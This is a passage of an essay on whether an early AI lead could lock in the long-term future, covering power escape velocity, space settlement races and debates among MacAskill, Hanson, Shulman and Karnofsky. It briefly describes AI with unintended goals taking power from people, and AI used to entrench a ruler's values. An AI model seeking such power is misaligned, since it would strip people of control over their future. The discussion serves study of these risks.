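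A first mover could start with temporary control and repeatedly extend it. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure only ten years in power at first, but use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 20 such periods, the government would have lasted more than ten million years.

Whether an early outcome lasts depends heavily on the risk in each period. If leaders have a 95% chance of keeping control through each period, their chance of getting through all 20 is 36%. If they have a 70% chance each time, it is less than 0.1%. Removing one cause of change may achieve little while others remain. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

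A commercial lead also gives a company much less control than MacAskill's leaders have. Boulding and Christen's pioneers stayed ahead in profit for 12 to 14 years, longer than his first period, but higher profits do not give a company an army or the power to stop rivals from organising. Harrow would have to turn its lead into political power, or supply a government that did.

A group can reach escape velocity without developing technology quickly. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have done so for some of their liberal values, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into lasting institutions. The founders' influence would then have come from a constitution they wrote more than two centuries before AGI.

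An early outcome could also become permanent without a single winner. Two countries could build AI systems to enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty. A country in second place could then keep its share of power indefinitely, which would give it less reason to race.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good the future could be by roughly a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If the future were equally likely to be excellent or worthless, events that shifted the odds to 79% and 21%, in either direction, would reduce the variance by a third. He therefore expects this century to change the odds substantially but leave much undecided.

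The figure is MacAskill's judgement, not a calculation. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction and AI taking power from people. But the figure covers every way in which events this century could shape the future, so the share that depends on who develops AI first must be smaller than a third. Variance would also fall if this century made a good future more certain.

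### First come, first served in space

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, without anyone enforcing a set of values. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would control almost all its resources. A country that temporarily produced 90% of world output because of better technology could keep that share if it claimed 90% of the solar system's resources before others caught up.

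In this example, space preserves dominance that the country already had. Space could create dominance only if the race for it were close to winner-take-all, so that a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the resources. Davidson thinks this is plausible but does not settle the question. Rivals who foresaw this outcome would try to prevent it, although the leader might promise to respect their sovereignty. A commenter on the online essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that space would be decisive, because growth on Earth might make one actor dominant before it left the planet.

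MacAskill argues that if settled star systems are much easier to defend than to take, a situation called defence-dominance, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. A rule of "finders keepers" would then favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement might also become possible soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in our galaxy and to other galaxies.

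The first developer to launch interstellar probes will reach most stars first only if later probes are no faster, for instance because the designs are already close to the limits of physics. Suppose one developer, Harrow, launches probes from Earth at half the speed of light, and another, Linden, launches six months later with probes that travel 1% faster. Linden's probes overtake Harrow's about 25 light-years out and, in a galaxy roughly 100,000 light-years across, reach almost every star first. If Linden spent the six months on testing that added nothing to speed, Harrow's probes would arrive first everywhere.

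Wiblin draws on an analysis by Beren Millidge to argue that known physics strongly favours defenders in a war between galaxies. One reason, according to an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), is that an invading fleet must carry the fuel it needs to slow down on arrival. If its engines expelled exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping from half the speed of light would take about 240 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrived.

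The first settlers would have had to brake just as much, but they would have had time since then to build defences from local materials. Missiles don't need to brake, however, so an attacker might be able to destroy a settlement that it could not capture, and the threat alone could force the owner to give something up.

Conditions near Earth may favour attackers. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, in moving and supplying spacecraft, and in tracking objects in space all help the attacking side. A race to claim the solar system's resources would begin near Earth, so the first country to claim them might lose them before distance could protect it.

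### Whether competition favours the fastest settlers

Even if no single power controlled space, the fastest settlers might take most of it. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonies that send out probes to found further colonies. The first probe to reach a site keeps it, and nobody can enforce a prior claim. If a colony launches *N* probes and one in *A* survives the journey, it founds this many new colonies on average:

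*G = N/A*

Suppose a colony at the frontier launches 100 probes and one in ten survives, so *G*, the expected number of successors, is 10. It could instead leave sooner, when it can launch only ten probes, and still expect one successor, which would be further ahead. Colonies that make this trade eventually take over the frontier, and *G* falls to 1, where no colony can go faster without dying out. The frontier is then occupied by colonies that value speed above everything else, regardless of what the first settlers wanted.

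Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' preferences rush to catch up with the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations.

However, the winners in Hanson's model would be the colonists who spread fastest in the long run, who are not necessarily the first to leave. He finds two cases in which colonists should wait to launch until growth at home has slowed, because fast-growing resources can produce more probes later. He infers that colonists with these competitive preferences would not leave our solar system until economic growth, which has sped up through history, had begun to slow.

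Carl Shulman, one of Finnveden's co-authors, replied on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagines "Locusts", who care only about expansion, competing with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill space with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed and wait to create those lives until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies. Their probes must carry some extra instructions, which Shulman thinks might slow them by one part in a trillion. After a journey of ten billion light-years, they would be less than four days behind. A six-month head start would matter about 50 times as much.

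Shulman added that the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach, so selection for speed would have limited time to work. Hanson agreed in the comments that patient settlers could keep a large share if they controlled much of the early frontier, but said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a person.

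Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson assumed short journeys, with a new generation of colonies at each stop. If probes fly directly to distant galaxies, there are few generations and so less selection for ever greater speed. Hanson (2008) accepts that settlers' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

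The dispute resembles Christiano's strategy-stealing argument, because the careful side keeps up by copying the fast side and pursuing its own goals later. Shulman's argument works only if the probes' goals survive for billions of years, the same assumption that makes lock-in possible. People who doubt that values can last that long therefore have more reason to fear that competition will favour the fastest.

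### Doubts about lasting stability

Powerful people have often wanted their arrangements to last and have nearly always failed, which is a reason to doubt that an early outcome could become permanent. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls MacAskill's claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" contentious. MacAskill answers that past change does not guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles. The analogy shows only that an unstable process can end, so his case depends on whether technology would remove the causes of past instability.

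Hanson doubts that an early outcome would become permanent. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book on Overcoming Bias, argues that immortality is not enough to keep values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software never ages, but people keep altering it and it tends to stop working well. Hanson thinks permanent control by one power is plausible only after an extremely sudden leap in AI, which he does not expect.

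Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this objection. Companies change because their staff change, and software fails largely because people modify it or the systems around it. Neither process would alter a sealed copy of an AI that the institution could restart at will. But the copy would still have to judge a world it had never seen. Halting progress in technology and philosophy would make that easier, though it could leave the institution weaker than any outsider who kept developing.

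In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks advanced technology could greatly reduce instability from death, generational change, natural events and governments' limited control over their populations. Competition between societies is harder to remove, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad.

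Karnofsky suggests three ways this competition might end. A developer a few months ahead of the others could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in science and technology. The major powers could agree to divide the galaxy, or settlements in space could prove easy to defend. Only the first requires a fast developer to defeat everyone else.

The future could be predictable even if competition continued. Karnofsky worries that competition might favour ambitious, aggressive beings that are always working, until they populated most of the galaxy. He distinguishes this from a truly open future, which people might have to protect deliberately. So later generations may not be free to choose their future even if there is no permanent ruler.

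These writers share a source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. They present essentially one argument, which several people have found persuasive. Karnofsky relies on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, *Value lock-in notes* (2021). Riedel was then one of Finnveden's co-authors on the essay that MacAskill summarises in his account of AGI-based institutions.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that even a small yearly chance of lock-in adds up. A chance of 0.1% a year reaches 63% over a thousand years. This supports eventual lock-in but weakens the case for hurrying, because the power that achieves it could arrive centuries after the first AGI.

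Hanson expects any power from Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, which could limit how long an early outcome lasts. Finnveden and colleagues also treat aliens as the main exception to their argument, but their definition of lock-in would still include an outcome that lasted a billion years.

### Leaders who keep their options open

A leader with the power to settle the future might choose to leave it open. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) uses "viatopia" to mean a society on course for a nearly ideal outcome, whatever that proves to be. He proposes keeping the future open by the logic of escape velocity, with each temporary measure giving people time to work out the next. The country leading in AI could pause development for a month, then extend the pause if it needed more time to think. It could also call a global convention to write a one-year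 constitution, which delegates would then renegotiate.

MacAskill thinks the leader could pause alone for a month and still keep its lead. If China is six to twelve months behind the United States, as Amodei estimates, a one-month pause would use up a twelfth to a sixth of the American lead. Repeated extensions would soon exhaust the lead unless China also paused or faster AI progress had already widened the gap.

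Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's proposal, argued that the two kinds of escape velocity differ in motive. A ruler who wants to keep power has the same motive at every step, but a leader who has paused once may not want to pause again. Watts also warned that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself gradually produce lock-in.

### Whether the lasting outcome would be worse

Permanence alone does not make an outcome bad, and Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from taking hold later. Anyone arguing that a fast developer would do harm must also show that its outcome would be worse than another that people could actually have reached.

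A leader that secures its power during a few turbulent years has little time to notice its own moral mistakes and may never have to answer critics afterwards, which gives some reason to expect those mistakes to last. MacAskill adds that people who seek supreme power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. That is a reason to fear ruthless leaders, but they need not be the fastest developers, since an elected government could win the race and a dictator could move cautiously.

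A careful leader could also entrench its errors. Linden can test whether its AI does what Linden intends, but these tests won't reveal mistakes in Linden's own values. If Linden shares a moral mistake common in its time, an AI that reliably follows its intentions will preserve that mistake. MacAskill worries that this could happen even without a dictator. Moral progress may come partly from new generations questioning the views of older ones, and people who can design their successors' values might prevent that questioning.

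Careful work on AI therefore reduces one danger and increases another. It makes a takeover by AI with unintended goals less likely. Finnveden and colleagues regard such a takeover as the probable result of building ever more capable AI without solving the problem of unintended goals. But careful work also gives people the reliable AI they would need to make their own values permanent. Six months of testing would do more to reduce the first danger than the second. Guarding against the second requires outside criticism and some way to reverse decisions.

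MacAskill wants humanity to debate at length before making irreversible choices, and to limit competition between countries in the meantime. In his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to impose those limits could also freeze values, and that people who want to restrain competition often assume they already know which values are best. MacAskill does recognise a "lock-in paradox", in which people must make some institutions permanent to prevent a more complete lock-in, but he and Hanson disagree about which risk is greater.

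Delay also has drawbacks. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that every year humanity delays settling space wastes energy that could have supported enormous numbers of worthwhile lives. But he concluded that people who care about this loss should still put safety before speed. If a good future would last a billion years, raising its probability by one percentage point adds ten million years of it in expectation, while Linden's tests delay it by six months.

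That comparison is less persuasive to people who care mainly about those alive today. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could have saved many of them, even a six-month delay would be a serious loss. The comparison also assumes that a delay only postpones the good outcome, whereas Linden fears that Harrow will determine the outcome first.

To include that fear, suppose the permanent outcome is worth 60 points if Harrow sets it and 70 if Linden does, and that testing would raise Linden's to 80. If neither company tests, each is equally likely to prevail, so the expected value is 65. Linden should then test as long as it keeps more than a 25% chance of prevailing. If Harrow's outcome were worth nothing, Linden should test only if it kept more than about a 44% chance. A careful developer that considers its rival's success a catastrophe therefore has the strongest reason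 to race, and should check that belief with particular care.
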